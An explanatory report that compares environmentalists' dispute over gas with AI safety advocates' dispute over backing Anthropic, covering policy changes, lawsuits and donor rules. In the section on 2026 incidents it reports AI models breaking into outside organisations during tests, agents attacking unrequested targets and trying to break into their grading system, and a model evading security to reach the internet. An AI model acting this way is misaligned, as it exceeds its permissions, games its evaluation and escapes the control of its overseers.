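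Screenings didn't happen at random. People who arrange to show *Gasland* in the library are probably already worried about fracking and might have organised a protest anyway. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing similar cities with and without screenings, and still found an effect on events over two months. That makes it more likely that the film itself mattered, although cities with similar census data can still differ greatly in how active their residents are.

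The film also changed what people talked about. In June 2010, when HBO broadcast it, Americans searched Google for *Gasland* more often than for "fracking", and more than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking also mentioned the film. The film barely increased newspaper coverage of bans. Hart Energy's *Gasland documentary underpinned anti-fracking movement* notes the industry's complaint that the film was misleading. The film could have been effective even if the complaint was justified, since Vasi and colleagues measured its influence rather than its accuracy.

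Their estimates also imply that, other things being equal, a city in Pennsylvania held anti-fracking events at about three times the rate of one in New York but passed bans at only about a sixth to a ninth of the rate. They didn't test these differences directly, and the activists' calendar may have covered Pennsylvania better. Still, Pennsylvania doesn't seem to have lacked protest. State law and an established industry are more likely reasons for its shortage of bans.

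The number of nonprofits of all kinds in a city had a measurable effect on events and bans, but the number of environmental organisations did not. Many of the groups fighting fracking were new coalitions of local people. If they could organise without much help from established environmental groups, a quarrel among those groups in Washington and San Francisco may not have held them back much.

None of this measures the effect of the division. Vasi and colleagues didn't compare places where environmentalists agreed with places where they didn't. They did find that richer cities and those with less unemployment were more likely to pass bans, which suggests that some bans passed easily because few residents needed the money from drilling.

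### McKibben and the debate over divestment

Researchers have studied another radical demand. In 2012 Bill McKibben and his group, 350.org, began urging universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then both at the University of Michigan, used software to analyse about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015, and published the results in a journal in 2019.

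Schifeling and Hoffman found that coverage of divestment brought other ideas into the debate. One was "stranded assets", meaning oil fields, mines or power plants that lose their value because climate policy prevents companies from using them. The people who took up such ideas were less radical than McKibben but, like him, talked about financial risk. In *Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published in The Conversation, Schifeling and Hoffman described the campaign's goal as largely impossible to achieve, but argued that it had made room for more moderate groups.

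Hoffman overstated this in his summary. University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* quotes him as saying that few journalists wrote about stranded assets or cap-and-trade before the divestment campaign. This is plausible for stranded assets, but cap-and-trade was the main idea in the climate bill that failed in 2010, and newspapers had covered it for years.

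It is also hard to tell how much of the change McKibben caused. Financial analysts at the Carbon Tracker Initiative had warned about "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and he used their figures to launch his campaign. Moderates may therefore have supplied the radical argument before McKibben made their own ideas more popular. And more newspaper coverage of carbon pricing doesn't necessarily lead governments to adopt it.

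In the study, divestment was radical in its aim but not its methods. Most campaigners held meetings, signed petitions and lobbied trustees. In the gas dispute, the Atlantic Chapter likewise pursued a radical aim through resolutions and public hearings.

### Experiments on radicals and moderates

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers randomly assign people to read about different kinds of activists. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

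In the climate experiment, participants read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Separately, the researchers varied its methods. In one version its members held marches and teach-ins, and in the other they damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

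Support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 when the other group was violent and 69.31 when it was peaceful. The moderates seemed less radical next to stone-throwers, and participants identified with them more. The animal rights experiment had a similar result. Violence didn't reduce support for climate policy in general, but it made the violent group much less popular.

A gain of under four points is small. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that it may be larger than it would be in real life, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and the contrast was fresh in their minds.

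Support for the moderate group did not differ significantly whether the other group demanded an end to fossil fuels in one year or in 15. New York's environmentalists disagreed mainly about what to demand, so these experiments give little reason to think that the chapter's call for a ban made EDF more popular with the public.

Online surveys of the public are less useful as evidence about EDF's bargaining with companies, which is what Brownstein had in mind. A gas executive who accepts leak inspections because a ban looks possible is responding to a threat, and needn't like EDF any better. Demands could matter a great deal to a threat of that kind, but the surveys can't measure that effect.

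Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the gas dispute in *The Radical Flank*. They asked 455 Americans to read about a fictional movement in Uintah County that wanted to ban fracking and had split into two groups over tactics. Support for the peaceful group was 3.83 on a seven-point scale when the other group rioted and destroyed property, compared with 3.56 when both groups were peaceful. The difference was too small to rule out chance. People who already cared about the environment seemed to favour the peaceful group more when it had a violent rival, but the evidence that they differed from other participants was weak.

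The violent group had clearly less support when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when both were violent (2.70), although its own behaviour was described identically. Beth Little complained about this effect, in which moderates make radicals look worse. But Little's chapter wasn't violent, and both invented groups wanted the same ban, so it is unclear whether the effect would also occur between peaceful groups that disagree about policy.

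The same researchers ran a British experiment at about the same time and got a different result. Among 485 people who read about a dispute over food at a university, the moderates gained a good deal from having a violent rival, and the radicals had no significant loss.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French participants, far more than in the other experiments. Blocking transport or damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and didn't help a more moderate group. *They're going too far* describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which moderates gained from the presence of radicals only if they openly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions.

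Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers experiments in which extreme protests again reduced support for the protesters, but there was no evidence that they hurt the wider movement. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates. The experiments show fairly reliably that violent or disruptive groups make themselves unpopular. Any benefit to moderates is small and depends on the circumstances.

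These results are also hard to apply to gas because the researchers mostly treated support for the moderate group as good for the movement, which makes sense if both groups want the same thing. In 2009 Pope wanted more gas, while the Atlantic Chapter wanted to keep drillers out of New York. If the chapter's demands had made Pope seem more reasonable, they would have helped him promote gas, which the chapter would have considered a loss.

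### Open disagreement and secret funding

The argument that a movement benefits from having both radicals and moderates usually assumes that each side acts on its own judgement and that everyone can tell them apart. The radicals refuse to compromise and the moderates negotiate, but they don't need to like each other or coordinate. EDF and the campaigners for a ban came fairly close to this. EDF worked openly with gas companies and eventually named the nine companies in its first methane study, though Kirkland reported that in 2012 it had declined to identify most of them.

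Secret funding from the industry changes how this works. Moderates can use the threat of a ban to get strict rules only if they are willing to reject weak ones. If the company offering weak rules is also one of their largest donors, rejecting them puts those donations at risk. Fear of the radicals might then lead the company to seek an environmental group's approval, which it could get with smaller concessions, so the radicals' pressure would end up helping the company. Regulators who think they are hearing from two independent groups of environmentalists would give the moderates' advice too much weight.

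Discovery of the donations can also reverse the contrast that the positive effect depends on. While the donations are secret, the moderates look reasonable and the radicals look suspicious. Once the donations become known, the moderates look bought, even where they had good reasons for their position, and the radicals can say they were right all along. Many Atlantic Chapter members drew that conclusion in 2012.

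The Sierra Club's position was more complicated than this, because its money from Chesapeake went to a campaign against coal. Chesapeake was an ally in that campaign, however self-interested, but became an opponent once the Club's members began to fight drilling. The Club had accepted one industry's help against another without a way of telling its members when the helper had become part of the problem.

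None of the research tested secret funding. Simpson and Dasch and their colleagues told participants nothing about money from the industry the groups were fighting, and the summaries of the French and Austrian experiments mention none either. Schifeling and Hoffman studied a public campaign, and Vasi and colleagues studied protests and bans without asking who was funding the moderates. A positive result from these studies is therefore no defense of the Club's arrangement with Chesapeake.

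A simple experiment could begin to fill the gap. Participants would read about two groups, one that wants a ban and one that wants regulation. Some would learn at the start that a gas company was funding the second group, some would learn it only after giving their opinion, and the rest would never learn it. Comparing the first two sets of participants once they all knew about the funding would show how much of the damage comes from the money and how much from hiding it. The experiment wouldn't show whether the money had changed what the funded group was willing to accept from the company.

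## The same choice in AI safety: whether to back the most cautious developer

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree much as environmentalists did over gas. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety advocates fear that these models could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. Some back the developer they consider most cautious because they expect somebody to build the technology anyway, while others oppose every developer.

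The developer they back is usually Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (*Fortune*, 2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion.

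Nobody seems to have compared this choice in print with the one environmentalists faced over gas, so the comparison below is this report's own. Some people have been involved in both disputes. Bill McKibben, who wanted Americans to skip gas, signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026. So did Phil Aroneanu, another co-founder of 350.org, whose new group is suing five AI developers. The statement doesn't mention gas.

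### Three positions

Anthropic has called its existence a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the legal site Lawfare. The company argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than with only developers who care less about safety. EDF similarly expected companies to drill for gas whatever environmentalists thought.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argues that a careful company at the frontier can influence its competitors by starting a "Race to the Top". Such a company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its good practices attract staff, so competitors adopt those practices to avoid losing people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He considers a halt to AI development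 "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Both of these statements come from the company itself, but people outside it often assume the same. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from a nonprofit that criticises the company, describes a "halo effect" among safety groups, which mostly assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer.

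Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants the whole industry to stop. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei's September plan amounted to slowing down to about 50, when "You need to stop the car!" After reading the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 50 had been too generous and he should have said 85.

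Four nonprofit groups, including Aroneanu's, took a similar position on 12 November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the groups, complained that the companies market AI "that they admit they cannot reliably control", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

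Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, judges each practice and bill separately. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praised Anthropic for promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, supported three bills that Amodei favours, and agreed with Amodei that a federal law shouldn't stop states from passing stricter ones. But he called the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards "still woefully inadequate". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies generally. He told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

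*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which McKibben signed, drew signatories from across these positions. The Center for AI Safety led the effort and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about dangerous AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They include the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, but also Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the developer xAI and now runs another AI company. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes this mix. A signature is little evidence of what the signatory wants instead, since coal companies would gladly have signed a statement against gas in 2009.

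### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

People who trusted Anthropic more than its competitors could point to its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched the company's precautions to its models' capabilities. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

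Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic argued that some of its old promises made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive said it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

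Anthropic now presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model against theft. GovAI stressed that Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had.

The company also took on new duties. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals. Outside experts review some of the reports. Anthropic says that in April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. It also announced that it had met two roadmap goals, but these were to launch some ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report, so neither shows that its models had become safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force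 since 8 July, keeps the reports, the roadmap and the outside review.

The person who led the rewriting defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. They accepted that people had easily come away thinking Anthropic would pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. As thezvi described in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thought little had been lost. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the harm its products could do now.

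Anyone who had backed Anthropic because of the pledge could now do little except change their mind, as with Kennedy when good regulation of gas didn't come. But a company can drop a promise without behaving worse, and Anthropic kept its existing protections in February and delayed a model in November. Its supporters did lose the assurance that it would stop even if nobody else did, which had been the main difference between its written commitments and those of other developers.

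### Whether a cautious developer displaces its rivals

Gas and coal plants both sell electricity. Customers need about the same amount whichever plant supplies it, so when a gas plant runs more, a coal plant usually runs less.

AI developers compete for customers too, but losing a customer doesn't remove the danger a developer poses. A business that switches to Claude may pay OpenAI less, yet OpenAI still has its current model and keeps training the next one. Much of the danger may also arise before a model has any customers. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta in which models broke into other organisations' systems happened during testing.

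A cautious developer may also make its competitors move faster. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a company can do more to raise its competitors' standards when it leads, but that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz seized on that last admission, because if a company can set an example from second place, its good influence is a weaker reason for trying to be first.

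There is some evidence that Anthropic has been speeding up. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. In the same article, Amodei compares recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He says Anthropic has chosen to drive at perhaps 90, still 50% faster than before, while it works out how to do so safely.

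Recursive self-improvement is researchers' term for AI systems building better AI systems with little human help. Many safety advocates fear it more than anything else, because the models could advance faster than people's ability to understand them. Anthropic has warned about it, but its share-sale documents also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic has pushed this further than any other company. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, accused Anthropic's leaders of "driving the race", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

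Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would go on without it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind them. If so, closing Anthropic tomorrow would delay a given capability by a few months at most. This is a good answer for 2026 but a weaker one for 2021, because Anthropic may be one of the reasons the race became so close.

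The arithmetic for gas roughly applies to AI developers too. If a cautious developer's work is half as dangerous as its competitors', more than half of it must replace theirs for the total danger to fall. If it is 90 percent as dangerous, more than 90 percent must. Any extra work it provokes from competitors has to be subtracted from the amount it replaces. Nobody has measured the share that replaces competitors' work, and it could easily be close to zero.

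This would be a serious problem if Anthropic's case depended on displacement, but Amodei expects Anthropic to make the other companies safer. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His argument is much closer to EDF's case for working with gas companies than to Pope's case for burning gas.

EDF's experience with voluntary standards was discouraging, since the Center for Sustainable Shale Development only ever certified its own founders. Anthropic has done better in at least one case. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei says that an accord between the White House and several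 developers then called for similar steps. Mowshowitz praised both companies' promises but thinks neither has fully kept them, because real employee-like access would expose trade secrets.

Although a cautious company can raise its competitors' standards, the February policy is evidence that they can also lower its standards. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but its competitors didn't follow, and it gave up the promise after two and a half years.

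### Whether anyone can measure the difference

Howarth and Cathles disagreed fiercely about how much gas was leaking, but they agreed on what to measure. Once researchers had aircraft and infrared cameras, they could narrow the range of estimates. There is no single measure of an AI developer's caution, so advocates have to judge by incidents, policies and delays.

The incidents of 2026 are a poor basis for a ranking. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several:

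- In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations.
- In August, Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a test.
- In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Anthropic and Google did worst by number of victims, but Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and a company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer to report. Google disclosed its cases only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The EPA had a related problem with methane when it relied on a study of companies that had volunteered.

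The severity of incidents would be a better guide than their number. Amodei described the incidents at Anthropic and other companies as similar to OpenAI's but "less severe". At OpenAI, a large group of AI agents had acted together, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. The difference seems real, though Amodei has an obvious interest in pointing it out. He also warned against treating the OpenAI incident as one company's failure and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them.

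Both companies have also slowed down. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns.

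On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It was also reassigning more than 100 employees to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had kept updating its best existing ones during the autumn.

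Amodei emphasised that no incident had prompted the delay. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since OpenAI slowed down after something had gone wrong. But on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Based only on what the two companies did and proposed that autumn, the difference between them looks small.

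Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström estimated the total delay this would add. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come before AI became dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. In September he had written that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the proposed law would provide just about enough time, while Anthropic's own experiment would provide less than a quarter of it. Both estimates are generous, because the company could keep using older models to improve its newer ones during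 each wait.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to mind the delay. This fits Amodei's claim that markets can reward caution, but investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart.

Comparing developers may become easier if evaluators who work inside several companies apply the same tests to each, much as the aircraft surveys of methane covered every operator's wells. Until then, calling Anthropic the most cautious developer is a judgement about its people and its record. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, after three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported his judgement that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

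### When one failure is enough

Each ton of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, whoever emits it, so a utility that cuts its emissions by half does roughly half as much damage. This is why, in energy, a lesser evil can be worth having even if it is still quite bad.

Some harms from AI, including fraud, ordinary errors and small cyberattacks, also grow with use. If one company's models cause less of this harm, customers who switch to them do some good. But the safety advocates in this dispute mainly fear a single disaster from which people couldn't recover. For that kind of risk, it matters much more whether the cautious developer replaces another developer or becomes an additional one.

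Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance of disaster. The table shows what happens if a fourth developer, with only a 2 percent chance, enters the field. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
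|---|---|
| Three developers at 10 percent each | 27% |
| The cautious developer replaces one of them | 21% |
| The cautious developer joins them | 29% |
| It joins them, and its example lowers their risk to 9 percent each | 26% |
| It joins them, and competition raises their risk to 11 percent each | 31% |

A developer that is five times safer than the rest still makes the world more dangerous if it joins them without making them safer. But it needs little influence to make up for this. If its example lowers the others' risk from 10 percent to about 9.4 percent, it does more good than harm.

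The result depends heavily on how much safer the cautious developer is. If its own risk is 8 percent instead of 2, it has to cut the others' risk by a quarter, to about 7.5 percent, to break even. So the small difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 matters, because the closer the two are in caution, the more good influence Anthropic needs to justify taking part.

Real risks wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar methods and may share the same hidden flaw. A fourth developer with that flaw would add less risk than the table suggests, but it would also be less able to protect anyone, because its precautions would fail in the same way as everyone else's.

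Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices developers and governments make rather than on fixed odds, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He may be right, and the table allows for this because its risks change with what developers do. But in 2025 he suggested there was a 25 percent chance that AI would lead to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News. Someone who takes that number seriously has good reason to ask for more than a slightly safer competitor.

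### Where the bridge leads

In 2008, supporters of gas could point to wind and solar as its replacements. Both were expensive, but a utility could buy them in small amounts and watch the price fall.

No such replacement is ready for a cautious AI developer. Anthropic follows each Claude model with a more powerful one built by similar methods. If the cautious developer is a bridge, it would have to lead to a time when people know how to keep powerful AI under control, and nobody can say how far off that is. Those who want to stop all frontier development are instead aiming for a world without such systems, at least until someone can show they are safe. That doesn't require an invention, but governments that distrust each other would have to agree to it and check that everyone complied.

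Amodei has a good argument that gas companies never had. He can say that his product helps researchers find its replacement, whereas nobody learned to make better solar panels by burning gas. He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He says that studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

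If he's right, safety research required some frontier development. But the argument is a much better reason to study existing models than to train stronger ones. Researchers could spend years on today's models, and Amodei's description of how much there is to find suggests they should.

Pope never said when gas should stop being used as a bridge fuel, and Anthropic hasn't given an end date for its own approach either. Amodei promises that if the company came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. In its old Responsible Scaling Policy, the company at least specified what would make it pause. The replacement relies more on the judgement of people who will have spent even more on the next model by the time they have to decide.

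Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei sees frontier development as a lesser evil or as good in itself. Pope left a similar question open about gas when he called it one of "our clean fuels". Only one of Amodei's three reasons against a pause, the one about authoritarian states, would disappear if everyone took part. The other two are that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He therefore seems to want the technology for its own sake, provided people build it carefully, which makes him less like a reluctant supporter of gas than the bridge comparison suggests.

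### A company founded on safety

McClendon was open about wanting market share, so anyone who knew who he was could discount his advice. Anthropic's founders left a leading developer because they were worried about safety, and they set up their company to protect its focus on safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the public good against shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of its seven directors.

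This protection has limits. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and shareholders holding a majority of the votes back them. Each co-founder held shares worth more than $20 billion after the company went public. A Harvard law professor told NPR that founders and employees might unite against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

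Anthropic has also made sacrifices for some of its principles. It is in a legal battle with the White House over restrictions on how the Department of Defense may use its models, according to The National. No comparable example comes to mind of McClendon giving up business for the climate. But the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. In his November essay, however, Amodei asks Congress to let states pass stricter laws and to leave AI companies' legal liability intact.

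A critic can oppose Anthropic and still accept that its founders are sincere. *Anthropic and Dario's Dream*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the company as honest and trying to be ethical, but argues that it badly underestimates how hard the problem is and spreads a dangerously hopeful story among people who work on safety.

Sincerity can even make a company harder to judge. The Sierra Club's members became suspicious of the case for gas as soon as they learned who was paying, because they knew what Chesapeake wanted. Many safety advocates have friends at Anthropic and share its fears about AI. Some hope to work there or, as the Center for AI Safety points out, to receive money from its founders. They have more reason to believe the company than Pope had to believe McClendon, and fewer people around them who would notice if the company were wrong.

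## What terms advocates could set before backing a developer

The Sierra Club's board rewrote its rules on gifts only after the Club had taken Chesapeake's money for three years. AI safety groups can write theirs earlier, because Anthropic's founders, employees and investors have promised far more than they have given.

### The money from developers and their owners

Some of the gifts have been public. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said the group couldn't use either gift to influence an election. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had therefore given at most a quarter of the group's money by then,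 and at most 40 percent after the second gift.

The restriction on elections is weaker than it seems. A week after the first gift, one of the group's political arms was spending $450,000 on a congressional race in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). That money may not have come from Anthropic, but a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Ridenour raised the same problem when he asked how Chesapeake knew the Sierra Club wouldn't use the company's gifts against gas.

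AI money also supports the other side. Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation* reports that executives of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a rival political network, Leading the Future. The network planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

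Anthropic also gives to nonprofits outside AI safety. In June it announced a $150 million programme that will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits to help them use AI. At least 400 host nonprofits will each receive a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. Associated Press' *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026) quotes Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a critic of such giving, as saying "the fox can't guard the henhouse."

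All of this is small compared with what Anthropic's owners have promised to give. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. It also matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees, many of whom can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive this money, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

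Some financial ties are hard to trace. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, gets much of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but they haven't publicly named it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient and is married to Anthropic's president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as saying that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The article also discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

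### Rules that some groups already have

METR, which evaluates models from several developers, has one of the stricter funding rules. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It names many of its donors, and it states on its home page that it accepts no payment for assessing risks. It does accept substantial free access to the companies' models.

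METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

Even under the stricter rule, money tied to AI developers may reach METR indirectly. METR accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. METR also accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. To rule this out, METR would have to check where its donors got their money.

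Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, works for developers but publishes a list of its clients. Its *Support us* page gives the year and purpose of each project, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but this rule doesn't address the source of its funders' wealth.

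### Publishing the source and size of gifts

The gas case supports disclosure more directly than it supports any other term. The Sierra Club's secrecy harmed its members' trust whether or not the money had influenced its gas policy.

An AI safety group could publish each large gift within a month, along with any conditions and the donor's stake in a developer. It should also disclose free access to models, because a group that relies on such access can lose it as easily as it can lose money. The Club's present rules would not be enough, because they mainly keep its board informed.

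Disclosure would drive away donors who want privacy, and it would help a group's opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a White House adviser and staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded, and that some people saw a conflict of interest.

A group could also disclose a gift and then quietly avoid upsetting the donor. Readers might even trust the group more because it had been open. Disclosure can't prevent this, but it lets outsiders compare what the group says about its donor with what it says about other developers.

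### Limiting dependence on one developer

The Club found it painful to refuse Chesapeake's last offer because it had to cut staff without the money. A group could make it easier to break with a developer by capping how much of its budget comes from any one developer and its shareholders.

The Sierra Club now treats a company and its subsidiaries as one donor, and does the same for married couples. An AI safety group would need a broader rule, because a hundred Anthropic employees may give independently but would all have less to give if the company's shares fell.

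The gas case only partly supports a cap. Chesapeake probably supplied 5 to 7 percent of the Club's budget, so a 10 percent cap would not have prevented the gifts or the scandal. The staff cuts are better evidence for keeping savings than for a cap.

Suppose a group has a budget of $10 million, and shareholders in an AI developer offer it $2.5 million a year for three years. If the group uses the money to expand, its budget rises to $12.5 million and the shareholders supply 20 percent of it. If the money replaces other donations, they supply 25 percent. Either share is roughly three to five times the Club's dependence on Chesapeake.

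Suppose the group expands and then breaks with the donors. The reserve it needs to avoid dismissing anyone depends on how quickly it can find other money or reduce its costs:

| After the gifts stop | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| No new money for 18 months, then full replacement | $3.75 million |
| New money grows steadily and replaces the gifts after 18 months | $1.9 million |
| No new money, but the group doesn't replace people who leave | $2.5 million |

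The last row assumes that employees who account for a tenth of the budget leave each year, which would close the gap in two years.

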